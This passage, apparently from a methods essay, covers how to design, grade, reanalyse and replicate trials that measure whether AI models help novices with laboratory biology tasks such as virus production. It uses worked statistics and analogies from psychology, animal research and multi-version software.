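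Once a developer has retired a model, a second team needs the developer's help to rerun the AI arm. A developer that kept a snapshot could restore it for a confidential rerun. If the snapshot is gone, the team has to use a newer model, and a higher ratio might then mean that the first trial missed an effect, that the newer model is better, or both. Testing both models on the same questions before the old one becomes unavailable would give some idea of how much they differ, though the scores may not predict laboratory success. Even without the old model, the second team could repeat the control arm and check whether novices without AI succeed as often as the first team reported.

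### How the definition of success changes the ratio

Suppose 200 novices, half of them with AI, each write a plan and then attempt three laboratory stages in order. Experts score the plans out of 10. The table shows how the risk ratio changes with the team's definition of success. The numbers are invented, and every row describes the same 200 people.

| What counts as success | AI arm (of 100) | Control arm (of 100) | Risk ratio |
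|---|---|---|---|
| All three laboratory stages completed | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| At least two stages completed | 30 | 25 | 1.20 |
| At least one stage completed | 75 | 55 | 1.36 |
| Plan scores 6 or more | 60 | 30 | 2.00 |
| Plan scores 8 or more | 15 | 5 | 3.00 |

One team could report that AI slightly hindered novices and another that it tripled their success, even though both counted correctly. In this example, AI helps people write a plan and get started but doesn't help them finish, which someone who saw only the top or bottom row would miss.

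Full completion is closest to the outcome that matters for security, since an incomplete virus can't be used as a weapon. But few participants get that far, so two or three can change the result. Intermediate steps give more information about where AI helps, although progress on an early step may not lead to a finished product. Expert-scored plans are the easiest to collect but the least like laboratory work. Their scores can be converted into a risk ratio only after someone chooses a pass mark. RAND and Anthropic reported average scores, which can't be compared directly with a laboratory success rate.

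Task difficulty also limits how large the ratio can be. If 55 of 100 people in the control arm succeed, even a perfect result in the AI arm gives a ratio of only 100/55 ≈ 1.8. The control arm's success rate in the Boston cell culture task was almost exactly this high, so no model could have doubled it. If two teams use tasks of different difficulty, they should publish the success rates in both arms, not just the ratio.

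The Boston data show the same sensitivity. Hong and colleagues defined both a milestone and full success for each task. For cloning, the risk ratio was 0.85 for full success and 1.21 for the milestone. For virus production, it was 1.54 for full success and 0.99 for the milestone. All these estimates are imprecise, so the differences may be partly noise.

In the virus production task, 18% of the AI arm achieved full success but only 13% reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. This probably happened because the pass mark for full success had been lowered and the milestone measured a different quantity. Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers who have to change a measure report results under both the old and new versions. A second team could then see whether the change affected the comparison.

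### Agreement between graders

Laboratory instruments can determine whether a sample passes, although two laboratories may calibrate them differently. Graders have to use judgement to mark plans and written answers. Even if they do not know which arm an answer came from, they may recognise text that a participant copied from a chatbot. They may also give it extra marks for fluency when the content is no better.

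To find out how consistent the grading is, a team can give the same answers to two graders. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who mostly say "fail" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

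Suppose two graders mark 100 plans. They both pass 20 and both fail 60. The first grader alone passes another 15, and the second alone passes another 5. They agree on 80 plans, so pₒ = 0.80. The first passed 35 plans and the second 25, so chance agreement is

pₑ = 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.575,

and κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53. The graders agree considerably more than chance would predict, but less than 80% agreement suggests.

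Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most plans if passes are rare, as they are in hard tasks. For example, if two graders each pass 5 plans out of 100 and only 2 of those plans are the same, they agree on 94% of the plans, but kappa is only about 0.37. Teams should therefore report the underlying counts as well.

An even bigger problem for an uplift trial is that kappa doesn't show whether the graders disagree more about one arm. Suppose each arm produced 50 of the 100 plans in the first example, and the first grader passed 21 from the AI arm and 14 from the control arm, a ratio of 1.5. The second grader's 25 passes could be split 15 and 10, also a ratio of 1.5, or 18 and 7, a ratio of about 2.6. Kappa would be 0.53 in both cases, so someone checking the trial would want agreement figures for each arm separately.

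Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the answers, training graders together and checking whether their standards drift. They also suggest minimum levels of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation of 0.70 for numerical scores. These steps keep grading consistent within one team, but they don't show whether a plan that earns a 6 from RAND's experts would also earn a 6 from the consultants who graded Anthropic's trial.

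Two teams could check whether they grade differently by scoring a common batch of answers. Each team would contribute some answers from both arms of its study, and a person outside both teams would remove the labels and shuffle the answers. Both teams' graders would then score the whole batch. If one team's graders consistently gave lower scores, the teams would know that part of the difference between their published results came from grading. To help show whether the graders or the scoring rules were responsible, each team's graders could apply one team's rules to half of the batch and the other team's rules to the other half.

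This would cost far less than a new trial because it needs no new participants. The batch could include a few old answers every year to detect drift in grading. If a team uses an AI model to grade, it should freeze that model too, or a software update could change everyone's marks. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the answers that best test the graders may also be the most dangerous to share.

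### Interviews, guidelines and a reporting standard

Practitioners have already run into most of these problems. Paskov and colleagues, a RAND-led team, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, six of them on biology. The team grouped the responses into nine challenges and nine remedies. They classed only one challenge, the risk that the model changes during a study, as wholly specific to language models.

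The practitioners proposed standard control conditions and shared task libraries, which a consortium could build to share the cost, in addition to frozen versions, AI training and measures against contamination. They also suggested pilot runs with AI agents in place of people, and closer analysis of the detailed logs that trials produce. For secret studies, they favoured advisory boards and tiered access, which gives trusted readers more detail than the public. They also proposed using staggered product releases to compare customers who have access with those still waiting. That may work for office software, but companies cannot observe how well their customers perform at tasks such as making a virus.

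These are informed suggestions, but Paskov and colleagues didn't test whether they improve results. The sample leans towards the people least bound by company secrecy. Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 agreed to talk, including only one from an AI company and one from a government body. RAND also issued the research as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in a series meant partly to attract informal peer review.

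Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines covering design, analysis and reporting. They note that organisations define "uplift" differently. RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from AI access. The UK institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Many of the guidelines are standard practice in medicine, such as naming one primary outcome in advance. Others are specific to AI. For example, the control group should have an interface that looks the same but has the AI features disabled, so that researchers don't attribute the benefits of better software to the AI.

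Following all 33 guidelines would be expensive, and their developers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether they improve studies. Some also fit biology badly. One recommends putting participant data and all study materials in public repositories, which an advisory board might reasonably forbid for transcripts of novices learning to produce viruses. But the framework also has a verification level, in which an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the analysis code reproduces the reported results. A second team could do that under a confidentiality agreement.

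STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only reporting. It has 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' safety documents. Under these criteria, a developer should state exactly which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, and how well human graders agreed. The criteria don't cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them, including to describe participants' AI experience and training.

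STREAM's approach to sensitive details could be used directly. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. The statement wouldn't show that the trial was good, since STREAM concerns the quality of the report and not of the test.

### The cost of a common protocol

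If every team used the same protocol, any mistake in it would appear in every trial, and the agreement between trials would make the mistake look like a well-established finding. This is a reason against adopting a single protocol, even though doing so would make results much easier to compare and save new teams from inventing their own methods.

The Boston trial would be the obvious template, but it has known gaps. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. If AI mainly helps with the parts left out, exact replications of the trial would all miss that effect. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't "rule out all the other pathways that you didn't study."

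The risk is greater because the teams share members with each other and with the groups that write the standards. Shen Zhou Hong, a lead author of the Boston trial, also co-wrote the interview study. Luca Righetti is a senior author of the Boston trial and the corresponding author of STREAM. Ella Guest co-wrote both RAND's 2024 attack-planning study and the interview study. A compulsory protocol could impose a few people's assumptions on teams that might have questioned them.

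A fixed protocol would also become outdated. A protocol that gives participants four hours of training in typing questions to a chatbot may be a poor test of a model that uses a camera to correct the user's movements. Teams would have to choose between keeping the protocol comparable and keeping it realistic.

### A small common core

I think it is better to standardize what teams record and let them choose their own tasks and participants. The sources support a short list of items to record.

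| Part of the trial | What every team would record |
|---|---|
| Participants | Laboratory experience, field of study and AI experience, measured before random assignment |
| Control arm | Permitted and blocked resources; AI use found in logs or admitted in an exit survey |
| Model | Exact version and dates of any change; safeguards on or off; tools and hours of training |
| Success | Number of people in each arm who reached each step, including full completion, with dropouts counted |
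| Grading | Whether graders knew the arm; results of double grading for a sample, separately for each arm |

I left out a common primary endpoint because there are good reasons to use different ones in trials of planning and trials of laboratory skill. With the counts for every step, a second team can calculate whichever ratio it needs. I also left out the reasoning test and the common grading batch. Both would be valuable, but the test takes up participants' time and the batch requires an agreement between teams, while a single team can adopt everything in the table.

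Such a list won't make two trials equivalent. If one trial recruits biology students and the other recruits philosophers, good records will show the difference but can't remove it. Statistical adjustment helps only where the two groups overlap.

Little of this would give an attacker useful information. Hong and colleagues published most of it for the Boston trial, including a list of permitted websites and the number of people who reached each step. Details of attack-planning trials are riskier to publish, because the steps and scoring rules describe what a good attack requires. For those trials, a developer could publish the counts under neutral labels and show the full rules only to the second team.

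## Reanalysis of one team's records by another

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND have already acted as a second team for the Boston trial, working from its detailed records. In a blog post published by SecureBio on 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to work out why AI models hadn't helped the novices more. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the study's metadata, then read chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Two of the four researchers had some connection with the original trial. Hong and colleagues thank Jon Sanders for helping to design and run it, and Nelly Mak for commenting on the manuscript.

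### The recoding

The team began with one part of the cloning task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and choose a method for combining them. This part needs only a computer, so Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model with enough context to get it right. A wrong choice also makes every later step fail, and the notebooks record what each person used.

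Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that almost everyone who tried knew what to use but most then failed at the bench, as you'd expect if manual skill were the main barrier.

But many of the 56 had requested incorrect materials along with the correct ones. The original code was literally accurate, but it didn't show that a participant knew which materials to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recorded what each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. They found that 27 people, including the four whom the original team had coded as wrong, had used a wrong combination. Another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

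| AI arm, cloning task | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 12/56 ≈ 21% | 12/29 ≈ 41% |
| Failed because of a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed at the hands-on step | 44 | 17 |

Both columns describe the same 48 failures. The original coding places 92% of them at the hands-on step, and the recoding places 35% there.

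### What this does to the case for manual skill

Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. The recoded figures weaken that claim for cloning, where wrong choices seem to have stopped more people than clumsy handwork. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

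That is probably too optimistic. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and therefore also better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 26% to 59%.

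Coding only the last attempt could exaggerate the role of wrong choices. Participants had unlimited attempts and could get sequencing results within a day. Someone might have chosen correctly, failed at the bench, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count this as a wrong choice, even though poor technique caused the first failure. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened. On the other hand, some of the 17 failures at the hands-on step may have been caused by bad advice about a later step rather than a lack of manual skill.

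A coder who knows that a participant succeeded may read an ambiguous notebook entry as evidence that the participant made the right choice. A second coder who doesn't know the outcomes could check for this by coding the same entries.

The notebooks show what people used but not where they got the idea, which the transcripts can help establish. Both teams found bad advice from the models in the transcripts, so the reanalysis mainly adds an estimate of how many people may have failed because of it.

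The recoded counts above cover only the AI arm, so they can't show whether AI access led people to make better or worse choices than the internet alone. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task. If 28 of the 76 had made the right choices, the two arms would have chosen about equally well, and half of those 28 would have succeeded at the bench. If only 18 had, the AI arm would have chosen better but done much worse at the bench, with a success rate of 41% against the control arm's 78%. Recoding the control arm's notebooks by the same rule would show which case is closer. Hong and colleagues reported that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison used the original, looser coding.

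The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's primary result, a risk ratio of 0.79. The success rates for individual tasks and the pooled estimate also stand, because task completion depended on measurements of participants' samples. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary that predates the reanalysis, describes the results as a positive trend without statistical significance, which is still fair.

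The comparison of smaller steps is less reliable. The AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps, but the cloning task counted requesting the correct materials as a step, and two other tasks had a similar one. Recoding both arms could change those results. The recoded figures also cover only cloning, so manual skill could still be the main barrier in cell culture or virus production.

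### Putting old questions to newer models

If bad advice caused many of the failures, a better model might have prevented them. Researchers can investigate this with a replay, in which they put questions from an old trial to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed much worse on poorly written prompts, which may matter even more, since novices often don't know what information to include. The team suggests that a future trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

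A replay keeps the question fixed and changes only the model. When the question has a known right answer, such as which materials to choose, researchers can ask it many times and calculate an error rate. If the old model is still available, they can also reword a novice's question as an expert would put it and ask the old model again. If it then answers correctly, it had the knowledge and the novice failed to draw it out.

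However, replaying a recorded conversation with a newer model can't show what the novice would have asked after seeing that model's answers. Suppose a novice asks which materials to use, the old model recommends the wrong ones, and the novice then asks how to handle them. A newer model that answered the first question correctly would never have received the second. Researchers can replay only the opening question, which leaves out most of the conversation, or include the old exchange, which makes the new model respond to another model's mistake.

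People may also misread good advice, ignore it or leave out a detail that the model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered randomized study, found that models alone did much better than members of the public using them. The text-based biology trial by Scale AI and SecureBio found a similar gap. A replay is therefore closer to a benchmark than to an uplift trial, although its questions come from real novices.

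Hong and colleagues couldn't export the files that participants had uploaded to Claude, so a replay of those conversations may lack the image or document that a question was about. Newer models may also refuse questions that the trial's models answered with their safety classifiers off. Unless the developer supplies a version without those safeguards, researchers can't tell whether a model that refuses could have answered correctly.

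Newer models still have trouble with cloning as a whole. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of attempts at developing a protocol. It failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. The failures were often near misses and seldom came from a lack of basic knowledge. Many involved errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for.

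This doesn't contradict the replay, because a model can stop making particular mistakes and still fail to produce a complete plan without errors. It suggests that a novice with a 2026 model would sometimes receive a plan with a flaw that an expert would catch. But a novice in a laboratory can learn from a failed attempt and ask again, and a benchmark that scores finished plans doesn't measure this. Only a new trial could show how often that would be enough.

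### Giving several teams the same records

A third team might code the notebooks differently from both Hong's team and Rodriguez's. Researchers in other fields have studied this problem by giving many teams the same data. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked teams to determine whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams chose different statistical methods and adjusted for different factors, and they reached noticeably different estimates.

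Whether the cell culture result from the Boston trial is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. In the AI arm, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues preregistered a one-sided z-test, a standard approximation for comparing two proportions. Before learning who was in which arm, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The one-sided z-test in its simplest form gives about 0.04, just below the cutoff. A two-sided z-test, which also allows for AI access reducing success, gives about 0.08.

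An analyst could defend any of these tests for this task, since successes in cell culture weren't rare. Two teams that agree about every participant could therefore disagree about whether the benefit is significant. The risk ratio is 1.25 whichever test is used, so anyone comparing two analyses should look at the estimate and its interval before statistical significance.

Interpreting notebooks and transcripts leaves more room for disagreement than choosing a test. A developer could give the same records to two or three teams, agree on the question in writing, and have each team submit its answer before seeing the others'. If one team coded the last attempt and another coded every attempt, comparing their answers would show whether the figure of 29 depends on that choice. However, each additional team gives more people access to sensitive transcripts.

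### What a second team needs

The SecureBio and RAND team could find the problem with the 56 because it had the notebooks as well as the original codes. A spreadsheet of final results wouldn't have been enough. The table lists the records that would allow a thorough reanalysis.

| Records | What a second team can check |
|---|---|
| Assignment list, attendance and dropouts | Whether the analysis includes everyone, in the correct arm |
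| Chat transcripts with uploaded files, dates and model versions | Whether the advice was correct and whether participants followed it |
| Notebooks and material requests from both arms | What people actually used and where they went wrong |
| Instrument and sequencing files under coded labels | Whether each sample met the pass mark |
| Browsing and application logs | Whether the control arm used AI on study devices |
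| Task instructions, coding rules and dated changes | Whether the team changed a rule after it could have known the results |
| Analysis code | Whether the published figures follow from the data |

Hong and colleagues collected most of these records and published their analysis code. A second team should also be able to use their instrument files to regrade virus production under the original pass mark.

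### Errors that no reanalysis can find

Some errors leave no trace in the records. Logs from study laptops can't show that someone in the control arm asked a chatbot for help at home. Researchers write in their notebooks what they believe they did, so a contamination they never noticed won't appear there. If someone swapped two samples before labelling them, every later file will be consistent with the wrong label. An instrument that always reads too high can also produce files that look normal, although a laboratory that has kept the samples could measure them again.

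A second team also can't fix the study's design by reanalyzing its records. Nobody in the Boston trial had to obtain their own materials, so the records can't show how people would have done if they had needed to. The records can't show how novices would have used a model that didn't exist yet, either.

Chance is the most important limit on a reanalysis of this trial. Random assignment may have put a few unusually capable people in one arm, and a reanalysis keeps the same people in the same arms. A second team can correct any mistakes in the count and use the data more efficiently, but it can't add participants, and only nine people completed all three core tasks.

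## Exact reruns and independently designed studies

A team that recruits new participants can follow the original protocol or write its own. Following the original repeats any mistakes in its design, while writing a new one introduces different mistakes. The better choice depends on how much of a trial's error comes from its design and how much from chance.

### A model of the errors

Imagine that several teams test whether the same AI model helps novices make a virus. Each team's result is the sum of four parts:

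result = true effect + shared bias + design bias + sampling error.

Shared bias is the error that every team makes, such as leaving out the stage where AI would help most. Design bias comes from one team's choices, such as its tasks, its pass marks and the kind of novice it recruits. Sampling error comes from chance, including which people joined and which arm they were assigned to.

The size of the last two parts is usually expressed as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The design bias has variance τ² and the sampling error has variance σ². Their square roots, τ and σ, are standard deviations. For uplift trials, it's convenient to measure everything on the logarithm of the risk ratio, so that errors that double or halve the ratio are the same size.

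Now average the results of k trials. Each trial has its own participants, so the sampling errors partly cancel and their average has a variance of σ²/k. In a set of exact reruns, every trial has the same design bias, and averaging leaves it untouched. The variance of the average is therefore

τ² + σ²/k for exact reruns.

If each team instead designs its own study, the design biases also differ and partly cancel, which gives

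(τ² + σ²)/k for independent designs.

Shared bias appears in neither formula because it doesn't vary between teams. If the shared bias is −0.2 on the log scale and the true risk ratio is 1.5, the trials will average about 1.23, regardless of their number or design.

Real designs are rarely copies of each other or completely unrelated. To allow for this, split each team's design bias into a part common to all the teams, with variance ρτ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)τ². Here ρ is the correlation between any two teams' design biases. Only the teams' own parts average out, so the variance becomes

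ρτ² + [(1 − ρ)τ² + σ²]/k.

Setting ρ to 1 gives the formula for exact reruns, and setting it to 0 gives the formula for independent designs. An exact rerun in a new laboratory probably has a ρ slightly below 1, because the staff, equipment and participants change even if the written protocol doesn't.

### What the model implies for uplift trials

The Boston trial gives a rough value for σ. Hong and colleagues reported a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, or −1.43 to 0.96 on the log scale. That width of 2.39 should equal 3.92 standard errors, so σ is about 0.61. This is approximate because the Koopman score interval they used isn't calculated by adding and subtracting standard errors. Applying the standard formula to the raw counts gives 0.65.

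Nobody has measured τ for uplift trials. The example below assumes 0.3, which means that about two-thirds of possible designs would give a ratio within a factor of 1.35 of the average design, apart from sampling error. For four trials the size of Boston's, the standard errors are

√(0.09 + 0.372/4) ≈ 0.43 for exact reruns and √((0.09 + 0.372)/4) ≈ 0.34 for independent designs.

The table adds a single trial, partly correlated designs and a set of much larger trials in which σ is only 0.2.

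| Trials | Standard error if σ = 0.61 | Standard error if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Four exact reruns | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Four partly correlated designs (ρ = 0.5) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Four independent designs | 0.34 | 0.18 |

If four of the larger trials averaged a risk ratio of 1.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.81 to 2.79 for exact reruns and from 1.05 to 2.14 for independent designs. Only the independent designs would rule out AI making no difference, and only if the shared bias is negligible.

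Switching from exact reruns to independent designs removes the same amount of variance in both columns, τ²(1 − 1/k) ≈ 0.07. That is 68% of the total for the large trials but only 37% for the small ones, where luck adds more variance, so varying the design matters most when samples are large.

Exact reruns also cannot bring the standard error below τ, which is 0.30 here, no matter how many are done. Two large trials with independent designs would bring it to 0.25. With trials the size of Boston's, it would take six independent designs to get below 0.30.

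People who pool exact reruns may not notice the floor, because the usual calculation counts only sampling error. The four large reruns would agree closely with each other, but the calculation would give a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.32, so the reported interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

These figures depend on the guess that τ is 0.3, which can only be checked crudely, by comparing two trials. The text-based trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* implies a risk ratio of about 3.4, while the pooled estimate from Boston is 1.42. If both trials measured the same thing, the difference beyond sampling error would suggest a τ of about 0.55. Four exact reruns of Boston's size would then have a standard error of 0.63, compared with 0.41 for independent designs. But two trials are a very poor basis for estimating a variance, and these two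 may well have measured different things.

That points to a weakness in the model, which treats every difference between designs as an error. AI may help more with one route to making a pathogen than with another, and an attacker can choose the route that suits them, so the average over designs could be falsely reassuring. If the average ratio were 1.2 and a τ of 0.3 reflected only real differences, about one route in six would have a ratio above 1.6. Teams that compare several designs should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

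The model also assumes that new designs are as good as the old one. A second team that starts from scratch may choose tasks that are too easy, as happened in the Los Alamos and Anthropic pilots, whereas a rerun benefits from what the first team learned. For small trials, the sampling error of each new design could rise from 0.61 to about 0.80 before four new designs did worse than four exact reruns. That is a fair margin, but the error from a task that everyone passes would exceed it.

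### Exact reruns in psychology

Psychologists have tested both kinds of repetition on a scale that biologists running uplift trials can't match. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with protocols that reviewers had checked in advance. It had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the samples received each protocol.

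Fifteen of the 28 replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Three-quarters of the effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the median difference between groups fell from 0.60 to 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Luck and selective publication together could plausibly explain much of the drop, since a small study is more likely to be published if chance has inflated its result. Exact reruns with large samples are good at exposing that kind of error.

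Klein and colleagues also measured how much each effect varied between samples (τ). Only one of the 28 effects had a τ above 0.20, and eight had values near or slightly above 0.10. Taking part online rather than in a laboratory made little difference. An effect that failed to appear in one place usually failed to appear elsewhere, so the original researchers couldn't easily blame a failed replication on an unusual group of participants.

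For uplift trials, this suggests that a careful rerun in another city would mostly test whether the first team's result was due to chance. But the psychologists repeated short tasks such as questionnaires, while novices in a laboratory depend on equipment and cells that may behave differently elsewhere, so their results could easily vary more between sites.

### Many designs for one question

Results varied much more when teams designed their own studies. Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, had 15 teams independently design studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. They randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the different versions. For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

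The teams' results must have conflicted because their materials measured or influenced different things, although each team believed it was studying the same question. Random assignment makes the conflict hard to explain by differences between participants. Small samples don't explain it either, since an effect has to be large relative to its sampling error to be significant.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, applied the method to a single question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, chose 50 at random and ran the 45 for which teams delivered working software. One design paid people according to how many puzzles they claimed to have solved and measured how much they exaggerated. Its competitive version added a bonus for outscoring someone else. Another had people compete at positioning sliders on a screen, then measured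 how much money they gave to charity. The 18,123 participants came from one online pool, and about 400 took part in each experiment.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. Four designs gave strong evidence of harm and one gave strong evidence of benefit. The standard deviation between designs, τ, was 0.169, larger than the average sampling error of 0.108.

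These numbers allow a check on the model. For 45 independent designs, it predicts a standard error of

√((0.169² + 0.108²)/45) ≈ 0.030,

which matches the reported 95% interval of −0.144 to −0.027. If all the participants had instead taken part in one design chosen at random, the standard error would have been about 0.17, more than five times as large. Counting only sampling error, the researchers would have reported about 0.016 and been very confident about a result that depended mainly on their choice of design.

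Having an expert panel pick the best design might not have avoided this. Each team rated ten other designs before the data came in, and the ratings explained virtually none of the variation in results. Huber and colleagues also classified the designs by how they measured moral behaviour and set up the competition, but those features explained only about 6% of the variation between designs. Selecting one uplift protocol as a standard because reviewers rate it highly would therefore be risky, as would assuming that a few recorded features will explain why two trials' results differ.

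The size of τ can't be transferred to uplift trials, because the psychologists used different outcomes and units and asked a very broad question, "Does competition affect moral behaviour?" A narrower question like "Does AI help novices clone DNA?" leaves less room for different designs. But a developer has to decide something closer to "Does this model significantly help people make a biological weapon?", which is also broad.

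### Laboratories and animal studies

Uplift trials that use living cells may have more in common with animal research, where scientists have long tried to keep conditions as uniform as possible. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, simulated the effects of this uniformity. They started with 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents, and treated the pooled result, a 48% reduction in damage, as the true effect.

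Each simulation drew 24 animals in total, based on the results of one, two, three or four studies. With one study, the 95% confidence interval contained the assumed truth only 48% of the time. With two, three and four studies, the figure rose to 73%, 83% and 87%. Adding more animals to a single laboratory's study made the interval narrower and less likely to include the truth.

The largest gain came from adding a second laboratory. This matches the model, in which going from one independent design to two halves the design variance, while going from three to four removes only a twelfth of the original variance. If developers can afford only one extra trial, it could still help a great deal.

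Spreading the animals over several laboratories didn't always help. With only 12 animals in total, the chance of missing a real effect rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three. Voelkl and colleagues recommend using several laboratories when a single-laboratory study of the same total size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Boston trial had too few successes to come close to that chance, so dividing the same number of novices among several designs would be a poor plan.

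Each simulated laboratory was based on a separate published study, and those studies differed in species, strains and procedures as well as location. The results are therefore better evidence for independent designs than for exact reruns at several sites. The simulation also can't reveal any bias the published studies share, because it treats their average as the truth.

In a later experiment, *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper way to introduce variety. Six laboratories each ran the same tests on one group of mice from a single breeding site and another group from five other sites. If the breeding site mattered much, the mixed groups should have given more consistent results. About 76% of the estimates from mixed groups were within the interval for the combined average, compared with 74%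 for the uniform groups, a negligible difference.

Breeding site explained only 4% of the variation in results, while the laboratory explained 11%, even though the same person ran the tests in every laboratory with the same equipment. The six breeding sites belonged to only three companies, which may have kept their animals in similar conditions. An earlier six-laboratory study, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, varied the animals' ages and cages. This tended to make results more consistent, but not enough to offset the large differences between laboratories.

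Variety therefore helps only if teams vary something that affects the result. Recruiting novices from three universities may help as little as buying mice from three breeders if the tasks or the laboratory matter more. The experiment by Jaric and colleagues also supports doing exact reruns somewhere else, because a trial repeated in the same rooms would still be subject to any peculiarities of those rooms.

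### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions, and accepting the majority's answer. This works extremely well if the versions fail independently, since two versions that each fail once in a thousand tests would fail together only once in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million new cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

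Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Some parts of the problem were difficult in ways that led students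 working separately to the same mistake.

Advocates of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misrepresenting their work. They had made the fairly modest claim that engineers who assumed independence would overestimate reliability. They had not claimed that multiple versions were useless.

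A recent repetition supports both parts of that claim. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests were written in three programming languages by models from several companies. They failed together 429 times in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Yet a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and most possible groups of three didn't fail at all.

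Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they found came from a flaw in their specification. Either way, separate teams can make the same error without communicating. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to prevent such shared errors.

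In uplift trials, the threat scenario plays the role of the specification. Two contractors who work in different countries and never communicate might still both test a lone novice who types questions into a chatbot and receives all the materials. If a government institute gave both of them the scenario, they might not know that they shared it. Secrecy makes the problem harder to detect, because outsiders who see two similar results can't tell how similar the designs were.

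This raises ρ in the formula. With four large trials and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error was 0.26, compared with 0.32 for exact reruns and 0.18 for independent designs. Partly correlated designs are therefore still useful, as the majority votes were. But an assumption that every team makes is part of the shared bias, which adding more teams that make the same assumption can't reduce.

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways in which several components could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on luck. Teams planning uplift trials could similarly list the assumptions their designs share and have at least one team drop each important one. For example, one team could have novices work in pairs or require them to obtain harmless materials themselves. This would be more useful than asking for "independent" studies and hoping the differences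 matter.

### The dispute over replication

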